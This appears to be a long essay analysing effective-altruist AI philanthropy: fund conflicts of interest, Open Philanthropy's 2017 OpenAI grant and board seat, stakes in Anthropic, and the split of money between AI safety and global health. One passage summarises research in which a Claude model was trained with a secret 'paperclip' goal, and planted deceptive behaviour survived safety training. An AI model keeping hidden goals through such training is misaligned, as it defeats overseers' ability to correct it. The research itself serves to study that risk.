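Habryka was a manager of the LTFF, runs the company behind Lightcone Commons, and is one of its evaluators. To avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money, which would have been 5%, or about $100,000 on $2 million.

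A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement welcomed the waiver but wrote that bias over where the money goes is a more important conflict of interest than fees. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which the commenter thought was inevitable and acceptable as long as people recognised it. This seems right. Waiving $100,000 in fees removes a reason to send the money through the platform, but it doesn't affect how anyone uses their influence over the other $2 million.

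The managers had some other safeguards. Part of the money went to a fund with a different team, and splitting the balance meant the managers didn't have to lower their standards to spend it all. Lundin could make recommendations on the part they kept, but the managers still made the final decisions.

Two of the seven evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons when it launched, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also belong to MIRI, which has long depended on such funders. The platform does not restrict whom evaluators may recommend. Its staff give each application a star rating before the evaluators read it, and one reader asked whether the staff's opinions would end up directing the money.

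SFF has the same problem, though its published figures let outsiders check a little more. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both evaluators in the main track, and MIRI received $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the main track, so most of the grant didn't depend on MIRI's own staff. The figures don't show how each evaluator scored MIRI, or whether Soares and Bourgon hurt its competitors by giving them low scores.

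Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes Tallinn as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic, while SFF funds groups that want stricter rules for AI companies. Shapira, an evaluator in the 2026 round, welcomes this as a way to turn an AI company's success into money for safety. Tallinn's shareholding could also make a grantee hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if Tallinn would not mind.

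Funds could deal with much of this by publishing each evaluator's scores and ties to the applicants. SFF already publishes amounts by track. Publishing scores would make some evaluators more reluctant to give friends' projects low ones, so there is a case for delaying their release by a year or two.

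## Grants to and investments in companies that build advanced AI

Effective altruists have funded two laboratories that build advanced AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave a grant to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, and several rich donors bought shares in Anthropic soon after it started in 2021. Both laboratories are now very large companies. People in the movement still disagree about whether this money made AI safer or mostly made it arrive sooner.

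### A $30 million grant and a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance. In 2016, after a long expert review, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000, one-sixtieth of the OpenAI total.

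OpenAI could spend the money on whatever it liked, and most of its work at the time was research to advance the state of the art. Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

It wanted to be closely involved with an organisation in industry that had three features:

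- It was explicitly trying to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
- It was advancing the state of the art in AI research.
- It employed top AI researchers.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that certain AI laboratories would largely determine whether safety researchers had somewhere good to work, whether other scientists took the risks seriously, and how people discussed AI policy once powerful systems looked close. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description. It was unsure about a third company, Vicarious, which published too little to judge. A donor who wanted to slow AI down could use the same list to decide whom to avoid.

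Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about the field and get to know its best researchers. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might be a good or a bad way to reduce the risks, but OpenAI had since moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view.

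Open Philanthropy expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise readers, and said it would be too difficult to communicate all of its thinking. Its most important reason was that it thought OpenAI would fairly likely be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, with far more influence than groups that only work on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred being well placed to react over backing any particular line of research. It usually avoided providing too much of an organisation's budget, but this was less of a worry with OpenAI, which had other large donors.

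Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the term, when it would decide whether to renew. It would assess whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

### The advisors who worked at OpenAI

Near the end of the announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

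These connections mattered because Open Philanthropy had relied on its technical advisors for much of its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the right laboratories to work with, and two of those advisors worked at one of them. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. It had published outside reviews of MIRI's work when far less money was at stake, but it published none of OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff read the announcement before it came out.

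Open Philanthropy listed its existing friendships with OpenAI's staff among its reasons to expect good communication. This is reasonable, since somebody who lives with two of a laboratory's researchers will know a lot about the laboratory. But they will also find it harder to turn the laboratory down, or to say later that the grant was a mistake. Disclosing these relationships lets readers give the funder's judgement less weight, but doesn't give them an alternative assessment of the grant.

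### Hoffman's critique

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman published two attacks on the grant within weeks. The field was small, and Hoffman was a former housemate of Christiano.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that the grant was a mistake whether or not OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence. If it did, OpenAI had turned DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race. A laboratory that is far ahead can stop and check its work when it thinks it is about to do something dangerous, but one with a close rival may skip the checks, particularly if it trusts itself more than the rival. OpenAI's published results also helped other groups that might care less about safety.

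Hoffman thought the research would probably not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-term problem. Karnofsky would spend time on OpenAI that he could have spent on those groups, and newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would end up at a laboratory doing something else.

Several commenters thought Hoffman had misunderstood the industry. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed, so there was never a two-way race to prevent. One argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more to start a race when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, because Go matters so much in China, Japan and Korea. Another thought researchers would take safety more seriously if they heard about it from a laboratory whose other work they admired. MIRI had often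 struggled to get researchers to listen.

The commenters were right that there were many competitors, which makes it harder to blame OpenAI's existence for the race but doesn't show that one more well-funded competitor was harmless. Hoffman's prediction that safety organisations would find it harder to raise money has proved less accurate. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million that October, and its spending on the field kept growing.

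### Whether $30 million was a lot

Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for a grant worth 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. Some people thought this was cheap, but *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argues that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A year later, someone choosing where to give or work would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and assume that the experts approved.

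A commenter objected that the founders had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash OpenAI had. This was a good guess. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's biggest backer, gave about $38 million in total, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies that it spent roughly $32 million that year. Open Philanthropy was paying for nearly a third of that.

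That weakens Hoffman's argument about the price, but he had anticipated the objection. He argued that if the grant made OpenAI substantially bigger, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, replied to this kind of criticism years later. After reviewing messages from the time, he saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without the grant. He thought it most likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its first donors would have given more. He was very sceptical that the grant had sped up AI, and hoped it had slowed it down. He also denied that OpenAI had sold the board seat reluctantly. He said that young companies normally offer seats to their major investors, and he remembered Sam Altman, now OpenAI's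 chief executive, extending a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline.

One of the people arguing with Moskovitz compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with $30 million has a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a laboratory that already has $200 million, another $30 million raises the chance by only 3.5 percentage points, from 86.6% to 90.1%. On this analogy, a $30 million grant matters much more to a laboratory that can't easily raise money elsewhere. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. As a board member of Vicarious, he had seen investors keep funding a pure research laboratory because they liked the story and saw small signs of progress.

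Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant. But raising money sooner, with less to show for it, might have meant raising less, as he acknowledged when he suggested a smaller first round. The grant may therefore have sped OpenAI up a little.

### What happened at OpenAI afterwards

OpenAI created a for-profit entity in March 2019, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). The entity capped investors' profits, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that year, according to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, but nobody has published what he argued for or whether he changed any of the terms. From then on, OpenAI depended on investors who had given it more than 30 times what Open Philanthropy had.

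Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions, and they told Vox they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. Their departure was a bad sign for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because the funder had counted on OpenAI's leaders sharing its values, and some of those who most clearly did had decided they would do better elsewhere.

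Their departure also led Open Philanthropy to lose its seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky had by then married Daniela Amodei, and he left the board in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, with Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, voting in favour. Both gave evidence in 2026 in Musk's court case against OpenAI. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports Toner's view that OpenAI gave safety less priority once it had a for-profit arm. McCauley said a series of small interactions had made her doubt that she could trust Altman.

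Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Inside Philanthropy notes that Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, is the only member of that board who still has a seat. A commenter on *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* cited press reports that some at OpenAI had already wanted effective altruists off the board, partly because of how the press might cover it.

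OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire the chief executive but could not enforce its decision. Directors depend on staff and investors to accept what they decide, and by 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors had a great deal of money at stake. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had treated a board seat as a way to influence whatever OpenAI became. It had not discussed what would happen to that influence if OpenAI became very valuable, even though that possibility justified the grant.

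Defenders of the grant point out that the outcome in 2023 was uncertain. During the crisis, people betting on prediction markets thought Altman might well stay out. If he had, critics would hardly complain that the board had no influence. Another commenter thought the grant was reasonable and the mistake was failing to fight for the board seats afterwards. Both points have some merit. Hits-based giving shouldn't be judged on one result, but donors can still ask what Open Philanthropy learned from it.

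OpenAI kept its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, when it reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview, puts the foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, up from the 10–20% originally proposed. The foundation can also get more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nine people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves.

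Musk argued in court that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of his donations. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A donor who wants lasting control over how a laboratory develops would be unwise to rely on its charitable mission.

### Christiano's return

In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two housemates from the 2017 disclosure, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded a research nonprofit and then went to work for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will step aside from OpenAI matters and from all evaluations of AI models.

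In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that no part of the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it acted well. He asked people not to read his decision as an endorsement, and to judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify.

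This is the same argument Open Philanthropy made in 2017, but this time nobody announced a donation alongside the board seat. OpenAI evidently has its own reasons for wanting a respected safety researcher on its board, and Hoffman would say it is getting what it got in 2017.

One critic of Christiano resigned from an AI safety organisation's online community over the appointment, and argued that AI companies had captured much of the field. Others asked whether Christiano would speak out if the committee failed. He confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he had signed its standard agreement, which stopped former staff from criticising the company, and that he had not publicly discussed the agreement before. He owns no shares in OpenAI. Some critics found his explanation reasonable and trusted him to resign publicly if he had to.

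Such agreements also make it harder to judge the original grant. When someone asked Karnofsky about them in 2022, the year after he left the board, he said he hadn't signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. This is only one piece of evidence, but it suggests that a director who visits regularly can still miss how a company treats the people best placed to warn about it.

### The missing review

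Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the review it planned for the end of the three years. By November 2025 it had added no follow-up to its announcement, and a search of its website and the EA Forum found no review. Its database also showed no second grant to OpenAI. The lack of a renewal is weak evidence of its verdict, since by 2020 OpenAI no longer needed charity.

Donors have only a few remarks to rely on. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged the rest of the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. He added that people might be legally limited in what they could share, and that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel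 that OpenAI's overall effect was highly debatable. He said that faster progress was bad because it gave the world less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

Open Philanthropy didn't give even a short statement on whether OpenAI had passed the two tests. Confidentiality doesn't explain this omission, though it might be why Open Philanthropy couldn't list what Karnofsky achieved.

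### Weighing influence against speed

To judge a grant like this, a donor has to compare two effects on AI risk:

net change in risk = risk added by faster AI − risk removed by safer behaviour

Supporters and critics have both tried to guess how much the grant to OpenAI would speed up the AI race and improve safety. One supporter said it would be an amazingly good trade if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. The critic they were arguing with would have opposed the grant if it sped up the race by 0.1%, but was so unsure that a decent counterargument might have changed their mind.

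To use invented numbers, suppose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a quarter of that risk comes from OpenAI, and a good director reduces OpenAI's part by 1%. The director then removes 0.025 percentage points of risk (10% × 25% × 1%). If each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points, the grant does more good than harm only if it brings advanced AI forward by less than about a week.

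The money alone may well have had a smaller effect than that, but the grant's effect on who worked at OpenAI is a bigger worry. A commenter who thought this was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made also estimated that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter didn't think the grant was responsible for most of those people being there. But if it accounted for even 5% of a six-month speed-up, that would be nine days, enough to cancel the benefit in the example.

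The benefit is just as uncertain. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for alignment over four years, and one commenter thought this alone had justified the grant. Another pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work.

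On the evidence so far, the grant looks like a reasonable gamble that mostly failed. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted how important OpenAI would become, which was the hardest part to predict, but it overestimated how much influence a minority on the board could have. Whether the grant did harm overall depends mainly on how many people went to work at OpenAI because Open Philanthropy seemed to approve of it, and nobody has measured that.

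### Buying shares in Anthropic

Anthropic has been a company from the start, so its early supporters bought shares. Three of the best-known had links to effective altruism.

| Investor | Investment | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the first round in 2021, which raised $124 million in total | Tallinn, who funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Took part in the same round | Moskovitz, who has pledged to give away most of his wealth |
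| FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange | $500 million | FTX's former customers |

Anthropic did not say how much of the $124 million came from Tallinn or Moskovitz. FTX's investment was by far the largest, and charity got nothing from it. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its stake sold for $884 million, which Fortune reported went towards repaying customers.

A grant gives the donor no financial return. When OpenAI became valuable, Open Philanthropy had no shares to sell because it had made a grant, and the gain went to OpenAI's foundation, staff and investors. By contrast, an investor in a successful laboratory can give the profits to safety organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

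A donor who buys $10 million of shares in an AI laboratory and later sells them for $200 million has $190 million more to give. The purchase also leaves the laboratory with $10 million more than it would have had, unless somebody else would have bought the shares anyway. The laboratory is most likely to gain this extra money in the first funding round, when investors are scarce. That round also offers the highest returns and the most say in how the company is run, so a donor who invests early for profit or influence will probably speed the company up as well.

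Owning shares also gives an investor a financial interest in the company's success. A grantmaker who decides that a laboratory is dangerous can say so without losing money, though perhaps with some embarrassment, while a shareholder who says the same may lose a fortune, including money already intended for charity. Strict safety rules could lower the value of Anthropic, and so reduce the budget of a fund that depends on its shares and supports campaigns for such rules. An investor can reduce this conflict by giving the shares away early or promising not to control how charities use the proceeds, but the charities will still be better off if the company does well.

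In July 2023, Vox reported that Luke Muehlhauser represented Anthropic's first-round shareholders on its board. Muehlhauser had previously led MIRI and was by then making AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic also planned to let a trust whose members own no shares in the company choose three of its five directors. The first five trustees included Christiano, as well as a former managing director of GiveWell and the interim head of Effective Ventures, which was then Giving What We Can's parent organisation.

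The trust is meant to avoid OpenAI's problem, in which the directors most worried about safety had the least support from people with money at stake. It gives the trustees a majority of the board without relying on investors' goodwill. However, Toner and McCauley lost at OpenAI even though they were also part of a board majority.

Anthropic justifies building AI by arguing that researchers learn most from experimenting on the most advanced models. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox that lack of access to such models was holding safety research back. His colleague Evan Hubinger was then preparing to train a version of the company's Claude model with a secret goal, to say "paperclip" as often as possible, and test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. In January 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues reported from related experiments that deliberately planted bad behaviour could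 survive such training, and that it was most persistent in the largest models.

That result is useful, and an institute without a large model could not have found it. But the argument doesn't show how many companies have to build such models. A laboratory could instead give outside researchers access to its own models, and a donor could fund the researchers without funding the laboratory.

### When safety work makes AI more powerful

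Evaluators usually separate safety organisations from capabilities organisations, but a single project can advance both safety and capabilities. Christiano's best-known research at OpenAI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He was looking for a way to make AI do what people want, but the technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to use that hundreds of millions of people signed up. A reviewer in 2017 would have had good reason to call the early papers safety research, and could hardly have estimated how much they would help to sell AI.

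Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks how quickly AI is improving and why, raised the same difficulty for donors. Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. Governments and safety organisations use Epoch's data, but anybody planning to build a bigger model can use it too. Its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows the public how capable new systems are, but it also gives laboratories a target. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

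In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other researchers from Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company, Mechanize. It would build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could practise ordinary jobs, with the eventual aim of automating all work. Almost anyone would call this capabilities work. Critics complained that donors who wanted to reduce AI risk had funded the training and reputation that the founders were now using to speed AI up. Barnett had argued openly for some time that faster AI would do more good than harm, mostly because it could benefit people alive today.

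Grantmakers often count the people a project trains as one of its benefits. If they do so when those people join safety organisations, they should count it as a harm when they join companies that speed up AI. This applies even though Epoch and Mechanize are separate organisations, people are free to change jobs, and donors got the research they paid for. Grantmakers could also have asked Epoch's senior staff whether they wanted AI development to go faster or slower. Michael Dickens's approach to choosing charities, which starts with what the donor wants to happen, would have led to that question earlier than a review of Epoch's excellent charts.

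80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has been criticised for sending people directly to AI laboratories through its job board. Critics of the OpenAI grant had already suggested that such listings were one way the movement's approval helped OpenAI recruit staff. In the summer of 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board altogether. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, had just resigned, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and the company's exit agreements had become public. Arnold thought that, after this behaviour, OpenAI shouldn't be trusted to use a safety researcher's work for safety, and that readers would take a listing as a recommendation whatever 80,000 Hours intended.

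Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise preventing catastrophe. He still kept some of its listings because he thought people could do important work in those jobs, and he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs directly in safety and in information security, which were a small share of the company's vacancies.

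Barnes's rule is better than one that treats every job at a laboratory alike. Someone who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model probably reduces the risk, whoever owns it. A safety researcher's effect on risk is less certain if their methods also make the product more reliable, as Christiano's did. Applicants should also ask who would get the job if they didn't. If the next candidate is almost as good and cares just as much about safety, the applicant adds little by taking it, and might do more for an organisation that has trouble hiring.

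## The balance of money between AI and global health, and the charge that donors were misled

Since 2015, critics inside and outside effective altruism have complained that AI is taking money and people away from work on global poverty. Some also accuse the movement of attracting donors with appeals for malaria nets while its leading figures cared mainly about AI. These complaints are partly about where money goes and what members believe, which grant totals and surveys can test.

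### Where the money goes

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that effective altruist funders and fundraisers moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided half of it.

| Cause | Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | GiveWell's other donors (about $490 million) | Everyone else (about $490 million) | All |
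| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global health | 35% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 50% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate and other | 5% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, made these estimates with help from a language model and calls them rough. They leave out several funders that did not share their figures, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so AI's true share is probably a little higher. Global health gets the most money overall, but catastrophic risks would come slightly ahead without the donors to GiveWell, which spends everything on global health.

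Coefficient Giving's total spending stayed at about $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose by half in 2025. Its AI spending has grown much faster, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
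| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Yet in March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

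Figures for earlier years are less reliable. *Historical EA funding data* put the movement's global health funding at about $400 million in 2021. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* found that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term causes (including AI), and 23% for animal welfare. The update first concluded that the movement's funding was in steady decline, but partly withdrew this conclusion after readers supplied missing grants. One reader thought Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing half of its 2025 grants on catastrophic risks.

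Berger (2025) had already warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture, because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Since the name change, Coefficient Giving's website has shown only selected grants. Outsiders who want to know how it divides its money now depend mostly on the totals it chooses to announce.

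### The $1 billion for GiveWell

Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, then promised $300 million over the next three years, or $100 million a year. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving planned to give $175 million for 2026 and expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the figure to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

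Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving made it mainly because it now expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others. If many donors are about to arrive, they will soon fund the cheapest ways to save lives anyway, so a funder with cash today should spend it before they arrive. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can spend large sums well. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the expected money depends on some extremely volatile assets and may never appear.

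Taking AI more seriously was a secondary reason that Coefficient Giving put more money into bed nets and vaccines, at least for a year. Coefficient Giving thinks that advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone so much richer that global health needs less charity later. A funder with a fixed health budget should then spend it sooner.

To spend this much, Coefficient Giving halved its standard for health grants. A dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, down from $2,000. It thinks the new standard equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell lowered its own standard from 8 times the benchmark to 6 earlier in the year. The extra money will therefore do less good per dollar than GiveWell's past grants did, though it may still do a great deal.

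Committing $1 billion also isn't the same as delivering $1 billion of nets and vaccines in 2026. By mid-2026, GiveWell had committed just over $400 million from all its donors, nearly as much as the $418 million it committed in all of 2025. It expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

The announcement raised the question of fungibility for GiveWell's other donors. A commenter on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* suggested that they could support neglected health organisations this year and return to GiveWell later. Another replied that GiveWell's spending isn't fixed, and that more donations would let it make more grants. Coefficient Giving's policy partly supports both views. Coefficient Giving tries to keep its standard for health grants level with GiveWell's, so if other donors gave GiveWell a lot more, it might move some of its money to other health or animal welfare work.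 The policy wouldn't move that money to AI, because the standard applies only within global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving's split between AI and health comes from worldview diversification and from what its own donors want.

### What members prefer and where they give

Organisers have surveyed effective altruists since 2014. The results describe people who see the questionnaire and care enough to fill it in.

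| Survey | Sample | Global poverty and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 813 | 71% supported work on poverty and 41% work on AI risk |
| 2019 | 2,509 | 42% had changed cause since joining, most of them away from poverty |
| 2020 | 2,056 | Poverty had the highest rating, but it was falling while AI's rose |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | AI and global health tied for first place |

The 2014 figures come from *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues. They may overstate interest in AI, because the organisers shared the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell or Giving What We Can. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports how ratings had changed since the earlier surveys. By the 2022 survey, AI had joined global poverty as one of the two highest-rated causes (Jamie E and Moss, 2024, *EA Survey*).

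*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that 35% of respondents called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes including catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. The movement's actual spending in 2025 was about 50%, 30% and 10% respectively. Judged by members' wishes, animal welfare has the biggest shortfall and global health gets more than its share.

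Members' donations favour poverty charities more strongly than their opinions do. In 2014, 211 respondents had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, which made MIRI the fourth most popular charity, behind GiveWell's three recommended charities. In the 2020 survey, people reported giving $1.70 million to global poverty charities, about four times the $418,000 they gave to long-term and AI charities. But Rethink Priorities notes that only 20.9% of respondents said where any of their money went, and 1.3% of donors accounted for 60% of all the money reported. The ratio could have been very different if a few large donors who didn't say where they gave had done so.

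People who care about AI may also contribute in ways that a donation survey doesn't measure, such as by spending years working at a safety organisation or in AI policy.

### Staff time and public messages

The amounts Coefficient Giving gives away are a poor guide to how its staff spend their time. It chose GiveWell for the $1 billion partly because GiveWell does the research, so the commitment adds little to its own workload. AI grants take much more work. In 2025 its technical AI safety team gave away $157 million in more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on doing more, and says it prefers helping new organisations to start, which takes more work per dollar than renewing old grants.

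Its solution has been to decide faster. A typical AI grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. In 2016, one of its staff spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research before the funder gave MIRI $500,000. Speed makes sense for a funder that thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away, but it leaves less time to write down reasons that other donors could check.

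AI is less prominent in Coefficient Giving's account of its achievements than in its budget. Berger's letter lists five of the organisation's biggest wins, starting with the 100,000 lives it believes its health grants have saved, followed by a malaria vaccine. AI safety, part of a programme that receives half the money, comes fourth, after a campaign to build more housing. The health wins are concrete outcomes, whereas for AI Berger can only say that grants helped to start a field and that its researchers did important work.

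This difference would appear even if everyone were candid. Health charities can report lives saved, and any organisation writing for the public will put its clearest results first, as Giving What We Can does on its donation pages. A reader could still think that the movement spends mainly on malaria. Elsewhere in the same letter, Berger writes at length about AI and tells job applicants that hiring for it is urgent.

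### Whether AI crowded out poverty

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in California in 2015 and described it for Vox in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. He admired the movement and gave to GiveWell's charities, but he came away worried. He wrote that effective altruism had begun mostly as a way to fight global poverty and was becoming increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. He distrusted arguments that multiplied a tiny chance of success by a vast number of future people. He was also suspicious that attendees who worked with computers had concluded that the best way to save the world was to do more work with computers.

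This was a very good forecast about attention. AI had less support than poverty in surveys at the time, but the two were level nine years later. Open Philanthropy had only just started making grants in the field in 2015, and by 2025 half of its successor's money went to work on catastrophic risks.

Crowding out is the stronger claim that poverty charities got less than they would have done otherwise. The best evidence for it is that Open Philanthropy cut its funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million a year to $100 million, and AI grants then grew rapidly. An analysis in the comments on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* found that Open Philanthropy's grants for AI had risen while those for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. The extra money for AI must therefore have been new or would otherwise have gone to something else, such as health.

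The movement's totals make crowding out look less likely. Between 2022 and 2024, long-term causes shrank by a larger percentage than global health did. GiveWell's other donors then gave far more in 2025, as the United States and other governments cut aid, and Coefficient Giving restored its support several times over in 2026. The common reply to Matthews, that poverty funding grew in absolute terms, is therefore true over the whole period but not in every year, which would have mattered to a charity planning its budget in 2023.

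The money spent on AI could have gone to global health instead. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life saved by nets, the $351 million that went to AI safety in 2025 would have saved about 64,000 people. The cost per life would probably have risen with that much spending, but the number saved would still have been large. Anyone who approves of the AI grants has to believe they did at least that much good. Matthews doubted that anybody knew enough to believe this, and the growth in health budgets since then doesn't remove that doubt.

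The balance may soon shift towards AI again. Coefficient Giving expects its health spending to fall back after the surge, but it intends to keep increasing its AI grants as long as it finds good ones. Matthews has worked there since 2025, on a fund for economic growth and housing.

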